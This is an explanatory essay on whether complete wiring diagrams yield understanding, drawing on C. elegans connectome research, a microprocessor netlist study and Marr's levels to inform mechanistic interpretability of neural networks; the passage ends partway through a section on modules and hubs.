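# Complete Wiring Diagrams Without Understanding: What Neuroscience Suggests for AI Interpretability

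## Wiring diagrams, circuit graphs and tests of understanding

A wiring diagram maps the parts of a system and the connections between them. Biologists have published wiring diagrams of nervous systems, including a roundworm's in 1986. Enthusiasts have recovered the wiring of old computer chips by photographing the silicon under a microscope. Developers of artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, don't need to recover the wiring, because the file that holds a network already lists its connections and their strengths.

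Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an AI model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of their work consists of mapping those computations, so it matters to them whether a complete map of a system's parts and connections is enough to understand the system. Neuroscientists have longer experience of what such maps are useful for.

### Three kinds of map

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, depending on what arrives, sends out its own, mostly through contacts called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or a part of one, and the connections between them. Jonas and Kording (2017) point out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that nobody yet has the techniques to reconstruct, along with the wiring, how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs, including which chemical it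 releases and how each synapse responds. A connectome also omits signals carried by molecules that diffuse between neurons outside the synapses (extrasynaptic signalling) and the effects of neuromodulators, substances that change how neurons and synapses behave while the wiring stays the same.

The corresponding map for a chip is its netlist, the complete list of its transistors and the wires joining them. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch with three terminals. Engineers know exactly how it responds, so a netlist is enough to simulate the whole chip. Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's methods on an early microprocessor with 3,510 transistors and called its netlist "a full connectome".

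An artificial neural network consists of units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit computes its output by applying a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of other units' outputs. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next. This is why the principles by which a trained network works remain obscure even to the people who trained it, as Lindsay (2022) explains in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. The weights and the layout of the units together make a complete wiring diagram, which is enough to run the system, as with the chip.

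Interpretability researchers usually look for features and circuits rather than read that diagram weight by weight. Features are patterns of activity that appear to stand for one concept or variable, and circuits are groups of features or units that together carry out part of the computation. A circuit graph shows the features or units and the causal influences between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because they generally do not coincide with single units or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for them. A circuit graph drawn in terms of features is therefore already partly an interpretation, since whoever draws it has to decide what the parts are, which the maker of a netlist never has to do.

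### A circuit that adds

The gap between having a map and understanding it opens up in a circuit of only five parts. All five are NAND gates, each built from a few transistors. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each of them either 1 (high voltage) or 0 (low voltage), and the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuit as a whole has two inputs, A and B. Its wiring is as follows:

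- Gate 1 receives A and B.
- Gate 2 receives A and the output of gate 1.
- Gate 3 receives B and the output of gate 1.
- Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3. Its own output leaves the circuit as S.
- Gate 5 receives the output of gate 1 on both its inputs. Its own output leaves the circuit as C.

This list is complete, but most readers still won't see what the circuit is for. They can find out what it does by tracing signals through it. When A and B are both 1, gate 1 gives 0, so gates 2 and 3 both give 1, gate 4 gives 0 and gate 5 gives 1. Working through the other cases in the same way fills in a table of inputs and outputs.

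| A | B | C | S | C and S read as a binary number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | zero |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | two |

The five lines of wiring now shrink to two words: it adds. Adders like this, chained together, do the sums in an ordinary processor.

The same adder can be built as a neural network. Each unit has two inputs, each with a weight of −2, adds a constant of 3, and outputs 1 whenever the total is above zero. The total is 3 when neither input is 1, 1 when one input is, and −1 when both are, so the unit behaves as a NAND gate. Five such units, wired as above, form the adder. The map is now a column of numbers, mostly −2s and 3s, and is even harder for a reader to interpret. In a circuit graph of this network, a researcher would label unit 5's feature "both inputs are 1" and unit 4's feature "exactly one input is 1". These labels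 make the addition easy to see.

Saying that the circuit adds also depends on high voltage standing for 1, which the wiring doesn't show. If high voltage stood for 0 instead, the same gates and wires would no longer add. Given two zeros, the circuit would output one.

### Marr's levels and Lazebnik's radio

David Marr, who studied vision, gave what became a standard account of what a parts list lacks. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine means understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the machine does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles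 comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr noted that these conditions mathematically define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine writes its numbers and what steps it follows, for instance Arabic numerals added from the right with a carry. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The levels are only loosely connected, so very different physical systems can follow the same algorithm. A child with a pencil may add the same way the cash register does, and Marr mentions a machine made from a wooden construction set that played tic-tac-toe by the standard method that cannot lose.

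A netlist and a neural network's weights are both descriptions at the level of implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that researchers already know, formally, essentially everything there is to know about a neural network at that level. The convention that high voltage means 1 belongs to the next level up, representation, so the netlist doesn't include it.

Marr thought the computational level mattered most. He compared people who hope to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly, when the explanation lies in aerodynamics. He accepted that studying the wiring and interactions of cells in the visual system can explain how they come to behave as they do, but not why they respond to particular patterns of light. Towards the end of *Vision* (1982), he also granted that the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task, so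 a good map of the hardware should at least rule out some algorithms.

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, set a more practical standard in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined his colleagues using the methods of their field to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many working radios and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they would remove components one at a time to see what stops working, which neuroscientists call lesioning and AI researchers call ablation. One group would discover the aerial and name it the Most Important Component. A rival group would find a different part that some radios need instead, and a long controversy would follow. Eventually the biologists would have catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of every removal.

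Lazebnik concluded that the biologists could sometimes fix the radio. If a part has visibly burnt out, they can replace it. But the radio also has adjustable components, and if several are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will show it.

The essay satirises research on signalling inside cells, not research on brains. It doesn't argue against wiring diagrams as such, because Lazebnik's engineer, who can fix the radio, works from one. The engineer's diagram gives the electrical value of each component, and a trained reader can recognise familiar modules in it, such as an amplifier, even in an unfamiliar device. Lazebnik says in a caption that his own radio was still broken partly because its diagram had gone missing.

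### Four tests of understanding

Marr and Lazebnik ask for different things, and a feeling of insight is a poor guide to whether anyone has achieved either. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding. It is safer to ask what people can do with a map and with whatever they have learned from it. Can they:

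1. predict behaviour, including the response to inputs that nobody has yet tried?
2. foresee the effect of an intervention, such as removing or adjusting a part?
3. build a working replacement for the system, or for a piece of it?
4. give an explanation much shorter than the map?

Repairing Lazebnik's radio is a demanding form of the intervention test because the repairer has to pick the one change that will make the radio play music again. Lindsay proposes a similar test for neural networks, in which researchers use an analysis to form a hypothesis about how the network works, run an experiment that could refute it, and credit the analysis only if the hypothesis survives.

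Jonas and Kording suggest a strict form of the replacement test, in which people understand a brain region when they can describe its inputs, transformation and output accurately enough that a synthetic component could replace it. Marr had held his own work to a similar standard. His published theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, came to disappoint him because, even if it was correct, nobody could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm.

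Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a short explanation has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording attribute the complexity of a network that plays Go well to the complexity of the game. A short explanation is not sufficient for understanding, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand.

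Researchers disagree about whether brains and large networks have short explanations. Marr was encouraged by physics, which explains the behaviour of a gas through temperature and pressure without tracking each particle. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading because gas atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They would rather study the learning rules, which fit on a few pages, than the finished network. Lindsay is more hopeful and expects that researchers can find a description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise beyond their training data, and they concede that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. So when researchers fail to find a short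 explanation, their methods may be inadequate, or no such explanation may exist.

People can pass one of these tests and fail the others, most clearly when they have a perfect simulation. The simulation that Jonas and Kording used reproduces their chip well enough to run classic video games, so anyone can predict the chip's behaviour by running it, or delete a transistor and see what happens. But the simulation only runs the netlist, so it gives no shorter explanation of the chip than the netlist does. It also helps little with a difficult repair, because someone looking for two faulty transistors by trial alone would face about six million possible pairs.

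A short explanation can leave people unable to predict what happens when something breaks. Suppose gate 3 in the adder fails and its output sticks at 1. The circuit still gets 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 right, but it now gives 0 for 0 + 1. Nobody could have predicted this error knowing only that the circuit adds. Someone who saw only the effect of the damage might make a different mistake and call gate 3 the "0 + 1 gate", although it performs the same operation as the other four gates.

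A working replacement can also mislead, because it is evidence of understanding only to the extent that its builders worked from an explanation. A memory chip that stores the four rows of the table could replace the adder, and its maker would have learned nothing about NAND gates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Replacements are more likely to mislead now that engineers can produce working substitutes for many things by training a network on examples, without being able to explain either the original or the substitute.

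### The argument by analogy

People who cite the neuroscience cases as a warning to AI researchers are making an argument by analogy, with three premises:

1. For at least one animal and one chip, researchers have had a complete or nearly complete wiring diagram, and the standard methods of neuroscience have not let them explain from it how the system produces its behaviour.
2. AI models resemble these systems in the respects that matter, since in all of them complex behaviour arises from a great many simple parts and the connections between them.
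3. Interpretability researchers rely on methods of the same general kind: they map connections, record activity and remove parts.

The conclusion is that even a complete map of an AI model's internal circuits will not by itself let researchers understand the model. Hardly anyone disagrees if "map" means the list of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, start from that claim. The dispute is over whether the conclusion also holds for circuit graphs, which researchers draw to work out the algorithm from the weights.

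## The roundworm's wiring diagram and the circuits read from it

The animal in the first premise is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in damp soil and eats bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose it in the 1960s. He had helped discover how genes carry information, and he wanted to use the same genetic methods to study the nervous system. He proposed in a June 1963 letter to the head of his laboratory to "tame a small metazoan organism", meaning a many-celled animal (quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*).

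Brenner needed an animal that bred quickly enough for genetics, had behavior worth explaining, and was small enough that every synapse could be found with an electron microscope, since light microscopes cannot resolve synapses. The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Brenner searched the zoological literature, and sometimes the local ponds, for candidates, which he gave to the electron microscopist Nichol Thomson to slice and photograph. The first *C. elegans* gave poor pictures. It turned out to be a dauer, a hardy larval form with an impenetrable skin. Brenner liked the worm's other qualities enough to ask for a second attempt, and this time an adult gave clear images.

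Brenner expected the map to split one very hard question into two more manageable ones: how genes specify the wiring, and how the nervous system produces behaviour. By 1973 he planned to breed mutants that behave abnormally and look for what had changed in their nervous systems. For that he needed to know every connection in a normal one. He didn't expect the map alone to explain behaviour, and Emmons writes that it was clear even then that describing the structure would not be enough.

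### Fifteen years of tracing

Thomson set worms in resin and cut them crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick, or 20,000 to the millimetre. In a photograph of one slice, each nerve fibre appears as a small outline among many similar ones. To follow a fibre along the body, someone has to find its outline in each successive photograph until the fibre reaches a cell body.

Brenner wanted a computer to help with this. In 1969 he hired John White, a physics graduate, who built a tracing system around a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. The system never worked well enough, so White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced most of the worm by hand on about 8,000 prints. They numbered the outlines in coloured ink, and when two numbered tracks merged at a branch, they erased one and renumbered it. Then they followed each fibre again and listed its synapses. Every synapse should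 have come up twice, once from each side, so they rechecked any they had listed only once.

White, Southgate and colleagues published the results in 1986 as *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, which fills 340 journal pages under the running head "The Mind of a Worm". None of Thomson's series of slices covered a whole animal, so they joined parts of several worms into one "canonical" nervous system. Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, in effect females that make some sperm, but one stretch towards the rear came from a male because the group had no slices of it from a hermaphrodite. The data on the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, came from an earlier study.

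### Counts, corrections and differences between worms

The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, which White and colleagues sorted into 118 classes by shape and connections. Counting the connections is harder because there are three kinds. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that acts on another. A gap junction is a channel that lets electrical current pass directly between two cells. A neuromuscular junction is a chemical synapse from a neuron onto a muscle.

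Varshney, Chen and colleagues revised the counts in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009; final version published in 2011).

| Kind of connection | White and colleagues | Varshney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses between neurons | about 5,000 | 6,393 |
| Gap junctions | about 600 | 890 |
| Neuromuscular junctions | about 2,000 | 1,410 |

Writers who give the worm 5,000 synapses are using the 1986 count of chemical synapses. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* gives 7,000 connections between neurons. That figure fits the 1986 total for chemical synapses and neuromuscular junctions, although neuromuscular junctions end on muscles. It also fits the revised total of 7,283 chemical synapses and gap junctions.

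To revise the wiring diagram, Varshney and colleagues went back to the original photographs and notebooks, took new pictures of the old slices, and added or changed more than 3,000 contacts. The largest gap had been in the nerve cord along the belly, where the connection details of 58 motor neurons (the neurons that drive muscles) were missing. Some earlier analysts had filled it by assuming that the neurons already traced were representative of the rest. Varshney's team estimated that the new version was still about 10 per cent incomplete, mainly because gap junctions are hard to see in electron micrographs.

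The tracing was very accurate. Emmons reports that when biologists later made individual neurons glow in living worms and compared their paths with the drawings, they found a single error. So by 1986 the group knew the route of nearly every neuron, but not every contact along those routes.

In 2019 Emmons's group at Albert Einstein College of Medicine published maps of both sexes, after redoing the hermaphrodite's so that the two could be compared. According to Scientific American's *Worm Wiring Diagram May Help Us Understand Our Own Nervous System*, the hermaphrodite's 302 neurons connect to 132 muscles and 26 other targets, such as the gut and skin, while the male has 385 neurons, 155 muscles and 39 other targets. The new maps include estimates of each connection's strength, and they differ between the sexes even in circuits with no direct role in reproduction. Lab Manager titled its 2019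 article on the work *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System*, although most people had described the 1986 paper that way for three decades.

Individual worms also differ in their wiring. They all have the same neurons, but their connections vary, and Varshney and colleagues put the reproducibility of those connections at more than 75 per cent. White and colleagues found many of the smallest synapses in some worms but not in others. One neuron sent its fibre round the left side of the head in one animal and round the right in another, yet ran among the same neighbours in both. In one worm, a motor neuron lacked the branch that should have carried all its contacts with muscle, so it can hardly have done its usual job. White and colleagues treated this as an error of development and suggested that such errors might make genetically identical worms behave differently. Unlike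 a chip's netlist, which holds for every working copy of the chip, the worm's connectome describes a typical animal and matches no actual worm exactly.

### The touch circuit

A worm stroked lightly with an eyebrow hair crawls backwards if touched near the head and forwards if touched near the tail. Martin Chalfie, then a postdoctoral researcher in Brenner's laboratory, worked out with John Sulston, White and others which neurons produce this response. They published their main results in 1981 and 1985, before the full map came out, but they could work from the laboratory's tracings. They also had a laser that White had set up to shine through a microscope and kill a chosen cell in a living worm.

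The researchers needed to find the neurons that sense the touch, those that move the muscles, and the interneurons that link the two. They looked for the sensors by position and structure, and found six neurons with long fibres just under the skin, packed with unusually large microtubules (stiff protein tubes inside the cell). For the muscles, they could start from the motor neurons in the nerve cord. The researchers labelled the two main types A and B. Each type has separate neurons for the back (DA and DB) and the belly (VA and VB). The results below come from White and colleagues and from a later review, *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*.

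| Neurons | What the electron micrographs showed | What killing them did |
|---|---|---|
| ALM (a pair) and AVM | Touch-sensor fibres in the front half of the body | The worm no longer backed away from a light touch near the head |
| PLM (a pair) | Touch-sensor fibres in the rear half | The worm no longer moved forwards from a light touch near the tail |
| PVM | The same structure as AVM, but most of its output goes to a different neuron | The worm still escaped normally |
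| DA motor neurons | Fibres pointing towards the head, with input from interneurons AVA, AVD and AVE | The worm could not crawl backwards |
| DB motor neurons | Fibres pointing towards the tail, with input from interneurons AVB and PVC | The worm could not crawl forwards |

The last two rows suggested what the interneurons do. If DA neurons drive backward crawling and receive their input from AVA, AVD and AVE, those interneurons probably command a retreat, and AVB and PVC probably command an advance. Chalfie made this prediction from the wiring and earlier evidence, then killed the interneurons and confirmed it, as Scientific American recounts. The resulting circuit has two branches:

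- A touch near the head excites ALM and AVM, which act through AVD and AVA on the A-type motor neurons, and the worm backs away.
- A touch near the tail excites PLM, which acts through PVC and AVB on the B-type motor neurons, and the worm moves forwards.

The group killed motor neurons in newly hatched larvae, which don't yet have VA and VB neurons, so the experiment couldn't test what those neurons do. White and colleagues inferred that VA and VB neurons have the same roles as DA and DB neurons because they have similar shapes and the same inputs.

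PVM shows why killing neurons was necessary. It has the structure of a touch neuron and responds to gentle touch, but the worm can escape without it, and PVM cannot trigger an escape by itself. Its unusual output only hinted at this. The wiring also didn't show which motor neurons excite muscles and which inhibit them. The group inferred this from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm a hundred times longer, whose matching motor neurons are big enough for physiologists to record from.

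Mutants provided a further check, much as Brenner had planned. Two more classes of motor neuron, DD and VD, pick up signals on one side of the body and contact muscle on the other. White and colleagues inferred that these neurons relax the muscles opposite a contraction, so that the body bends. A mutant called *unc-30* has disorganised DD and VD neurons. When tapped on the head, it contracts its back and belly muscles together and shortens instead of backing away, as expected if the inference is right. Emmons describes a wiring fault that White traced in another mutant, *unc-4*. Its belly-side motor neurons for backward movement receive their input from the interneurons for forward movement, and the worm curls up when it should reverse.

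### A heat-avoidance circuit

Researchers later used the same approach on the worm's retreat from painful heat. *Temperature- and Touch-Sensitive Neurons Couple CNG and TRPV Channel Activities* starts from AFD, a pair of temperature-sensing neurons in the head. According to the connectome, AFD passes signals to only two pairs of interneurons, AIY and AIB. When the experimenters killed AIB, worms avoided heat at the head in 33.3 per cent of trials, compared with 93.8 per cent for worms given a sham operation. Killing AFD reduced avoidance about as much, and killing both reduced it no further. This suggests that AFD's heat signal leaves mainly through AIB. The remaining responses seem to depend largely on another sensor, FLP, since worms without AFD and FLP hardly reacted.

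The connectome narrowed the search from hundreds of neurons to two pairs, but it was not enough to choose between them. The experimenters concluded that AFD uses AIB for painful heat and AIY for comfortable temperatures, so the signal's route depends on the stimulus even though the wiring diagram is the same for both. For heat at the tail, they found a circuit from the sensory neuron PHC to the interneurons PVC and DVA. White and colleagues had already listed those two as PHC's main targets in 1986, without knowing that PHC was involved in sensing heat.

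In each case the researchers began with one behaviour that they could trigger at will, used the map to list candidate neurons, and then removed those neurons to see what the worm could no longer do. The map helps much less when any of these elements is missing, as with egg-laying. Laser experiments showed that a pair of motor neurons called HSN are essential for it, but the 1986 map shows hardly any input to HSN. White and colleagues could only guess what triggers egg-laying. They suggested that HSN might itself be a sensor, or that its signals might arrive as chemicals from elsewhere in the body, outside the synapses.

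Circuits are hardest to identify in the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. It controls most of the worm's more complicated behaviour, including finding food and avoiding danger. Emmons writes that no clear circuits could be seen in its wiring. The neurons have so many cross-connections that a signal could get from almost any neuron to almost any other in a few steps, so the map rules out few neurons as possible contributors to a behaviour.

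### The dispute over the map's worth

Most neuroscientists initially ignored the map. White felt that his talk about it at a 1983 symposium "went down like a lead balloon". At a meeting of vertebrate neurobiologists in 1981, people had shown so little interest that he gave away his meal tickets and went home early.

The argument intensified when some neuroscientists proposed mapping the human brain in the same way. At a public debate at Columbia University in 2012, Anthony Movshon, who studies vision at New York University, cited the worm as evidence against the idea. He acknowledged that people had built many elegant experiments on the worm's connectome, but said "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". It had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm, he said, and there was still no comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

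Most people who work on the worm consider its wiring diagram useful. Chalfie told Scientific American that the connectome had been "absolutely critical" to his group's work on touch, because without it they would not have known which cells connect to which. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University said that her group consults the wiring diagrams for every experiment and has learned much of what it knows about the worm's rapid behaviours with their help. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan, whose group discovered four light-sensitive neurons in the soil-dwelling worm, thinks nearly every study of its nervous system and behaviour has benefited from the connectome. The historian of science Ankeny (2001) argues more broadly that the early worm project was descriptive science, and that the later experiments and explanations could not have succeeded without the description.

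Movshon seems right about the connectome by itself. White and colleagues, who mapped it, had similarly concluded in 1986 that knowing the structure "does not in itself provide any answers" to how such a network develops or functions, though it would help people ask more specific questions. But the touch circuit makes it harder to accept that the map did not materially help people understand the worm.

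Chalfie might have found the touch circuit without a complete map. Physiologists identified the equivalent motor neurons in *Ascaris* without one, and Chalfie's first results came out in 1981, before the worm's map was finished. Good tracings of the relevant neurons may have been enough. Completeness matters more when researchers want to rule something out. When sceptics suggested that there might be an undiscovered connection, Brenner liked to answer, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" The heat experiment relies on a claim of this sort, that AFD has only two onward partners. Brenner's boast was premature, since a tenth of the map was still missing in 2011, but a partial map would not have supported such a claim at all.

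The two sides disagree less about whether to scale up the method. Bargmann opposed a "Manhattan Project for the connectome" because "We are not quite good enough at reading them", whereas geneticists already knew how to sequence DNA when they set out to read the human genome. Oliver Hobert of Columbia, another worm researcher, compared a connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving.

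### The four tests applied to the worm

The touch circuit does well on the four tests, with some qualifications. It predicts which way a worm will move when touched at either end, but this is weak evidence because the researchers already knew the answer and built the circuit to explain it. Nobody could work out from the drawing alone what a worm will do when touched at both ends at once, because that depends on which connections excite, which inhibit and how strongly, and the 1986 map records none of this.

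The circuit's reputation rests on predictions that held up under intervention. Chalfie correctly predicted what would happen if he killed particular interneurons, and the *unc-30* mutant behaved as White and colleagues' reading of the wiring implied.

For the replacement test, a hobbyist could use the circuit to build a toy car that reverses when bumped in front and drives forward when bumped from behind. The car would reproduce the worm's choice of direction but not its crawling, which depends on a wave of bends passing along the body. The explanation test is the easiest to pass, since the two bullet points above summarize a large number of listed synapses.

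DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, recommend the connectome as a source of hypotheses but say that it cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour. Some of the difficulty may come from randomness in the worm's behaviour. A worm looking for food alternates between straight runs and turns, and it turns more often when conditions get worse. Emmons notes that one can predict where this will take the animal, but that the timing of each turn appears random. Even a perfect theory of the worm might therefore offer only probabilities.

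Researchers can predict the effects of interventions in the circuits they have already studied, but they can do so much less reliably in the nerve ring, where a signal blocked on one route can take many others. They cannot build a replacement worm from synapse lists alone, because they would have to guess the sign and strength of each connection.

No one has a short explanation of how the whole network works. Sorting the 302 neurons into 118 classes makes the map more compact but doesn't explain what the classes do together. The best overall summary is that signals run from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, typically in two or three steps, but this doesn't explain why the worm moves away from a touch rather than towards it.

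## How well the roundworm's wiring predicts its neural signals

Nobody can calculate the worm's neural signals from its connectome without first guessing each connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits), strength and speed. The number of synapses between two neurons roughly indicates the connection's strength, but not its sign or speed.

Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* that electrical recordings showing which synapses excite and which inhibit are still lacking. Modellers therefore usually assign these signs by convention, commonly assuming that the 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA inhibit their partners and that all the others excite theirs. For some newer models, they infer the signs from gene activity, which indicates what transmitter the sending neuron releases and what receptors the receiving neuron has.

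Genes can also be a misleading guide to whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that AFD, the temperature sensor in the heat-avoidance circuit, excites its partner AIY, even though it has the genes needed to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate. The excitation occurs because AFD also releases neuropeptides.

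Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, carry much of the worm's extrasynaptic signalling. A neuron releases them from small internal packets called dense-core vesicles, and they can act on any neuron that has a matching receptor, whether or not the two are wired together. In 2023 Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues published a "neuropeptide connectome", a map inferred from gene activity of which neurons could signal to which in this way. The average neuron has more of these links than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*.

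The neuropeptide connectome has a weakness similar to the wiring diagram's. Gene activity shows that a neuron could respond to a peptide, but not how much of the peptide reaches it or when. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) also reports that related worm species differ greatly in which neurons make which peptides and receptors, although their networks are equally dense overall.

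### Stimulating one neuron at a time

For decades, researchers struggled to compare the worm's wiring with activity across its whole brain, because they could film its neurons lighting up but could not reliably tell which was which. In 2021 a group led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a worm whose neurons carry identifying colours. When the group compared recordings from these worms with the connectome, they found no correlation. According to The Transmitter, some neuroscientists couldn't believe the result, while others saw it as the ordinary difference between hardware and software. An independent team replicated the finding the next year.

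Those recordings were of spontaneous activity, which is weak evidence about causes because the activity of two neurons may rise and fall together when a third drives both. Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University therefore stimulated neurons one by one and recorded how others responded. Randi and colleagues reported the experiment in 2023.

Their worms had three sets of added genes. One made the neurons sensitive to purple light, so that a flash aimed at a single cell would excite it. Another made each neuron glow more brightly when its calcium level rose, which is a sign of activity. The third was Yemini's colour code. The experimenters held each of 113 worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes and aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second flash at one neuron every 30 seconds.

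The result covers 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and an observed one, 66 per cent of all such pairs in the worm's head. Randi and colleagues called a pair "functionally connected" if stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent, met this strict standard. For some of the others, they were similarly confident that no signal got through. Many pairs fell in between, often because the second neuron responded only some of the time.

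Some of these results fit the wiring diagram. Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons rose. Stimulating AVE excited AVA, as expected, since both interneurons drive backward crawling and many synapses connect them. But for a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, Randi and colleagues concluded that stimulating one neuron had no effect on the other.

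A mismatch between the wiring diagram and the measured signals doesn't by itself prove the diagram wrong, because a stimulus spreads along every available route. Suppose neuron A excites B directly, and also excites C, which inhibits B just as strongly. Stimulating A then does nothing to B. If C excites B instead, the wiring diagram is the same, but B's response is twice what the direct connection would produce alone.

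For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues built a simulation that adds up the effects of all the routes between neurons. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene activity, and speeds from common assumptions about how neurons behave. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones.

They scored the match with a standard measure called R²:

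R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average every time)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. Guessing the average response for every pair scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score. If three measured responses are 1, 2 and 3, guessing 2 each time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 has squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8, so its R² is 1 − 8/2, or −3.

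The wiring-based simulation scored below zero, even though Randi and colleagues rescaled its predictions by the single factor that fitted best. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to have larger real ones. The predictions therefore contained some information about which neurons would respond, but were very poor estimates of how strongly they would respond.

Wrong guesses about the sign and strength of the connections could have caused the poor match, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only the connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor.

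### Signals without wires

To test whether extrasynaptic signalling contributed to the mismatch, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms lack a protein needed to release the contents of dense-core vesicles. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections than the other worms, and their responses matched the wiring-based predictions somewhat better, though still not well. This is what one would expect if peptides cause part of the mismatch.

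The neuron RID is a clearer case. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and biologists already suspected that it signals mainly through peptides. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron (URX, ADL and AWB), although the simulation had predicted none. RID has no direct connection to any of them, and the shortest wired routes take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the *unc-31* mutants.

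Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that had a functional connection in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. One pair is the left and right AVD neurons, which belong to the touch circuit. Three of the four mapped worms have no wired connection between these two, and the fourth has a single very weak gap junction, yet stimulating the right neuron reliably excited the left. Signals within the 53 pairs were about as fast as signals elsewhere in the network, although neuroscientists have mostly thought of peptides as slow background influences.

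These pairs are only candidates, and there are probably more, because the search would miss any pair that signals through both wires and peptides. The added genes are a bigger worry. Worms with them crawl at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their neural signals may not be normal either. The method also undercounts inhibition, because a neuron that is already quiet can't visibly become quieter. Randi and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory, and they consider this a minimum.

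They acknowledge that their simulation may rest on wrong assumptions, but argue that the wired pairs that don't respond and the responses to RID are findings that don't depend on the simulation. The responses to RID are the stronger evidence. Opposing routes could cancel out and keep a wired pair from responding, but it's hard to see how a strong response could travel along a few fragile synapses that most worms lack.

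Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best, partly because they already include the signs, speeds and peptide signals that a modeller would otherwise have to guess or leave out.

### Modules and hubs

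A wiring diagram that predicts individual signals poorly might still show how the brain is organised. Network scientists often divide a connectome into modules, groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest, and assume that each module does a particular job. They also look for hubs, the neurons with the most connections, and assume that these have the most influence.

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested these assumptions by running the same analysis on the wiring diagram and on Randi's measurements. The paper also comes from Leifer's laboratory and appeared in PRX Life in 2025. In the first preprint, the wiring divides into 20 modules and the signalling into six, and the two sets overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. The exception is the pharynx, whose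 neurons form their own module in both. These neurons are nearly isolated from the rest of the nervous system, so this is about the easiest feature to detect.

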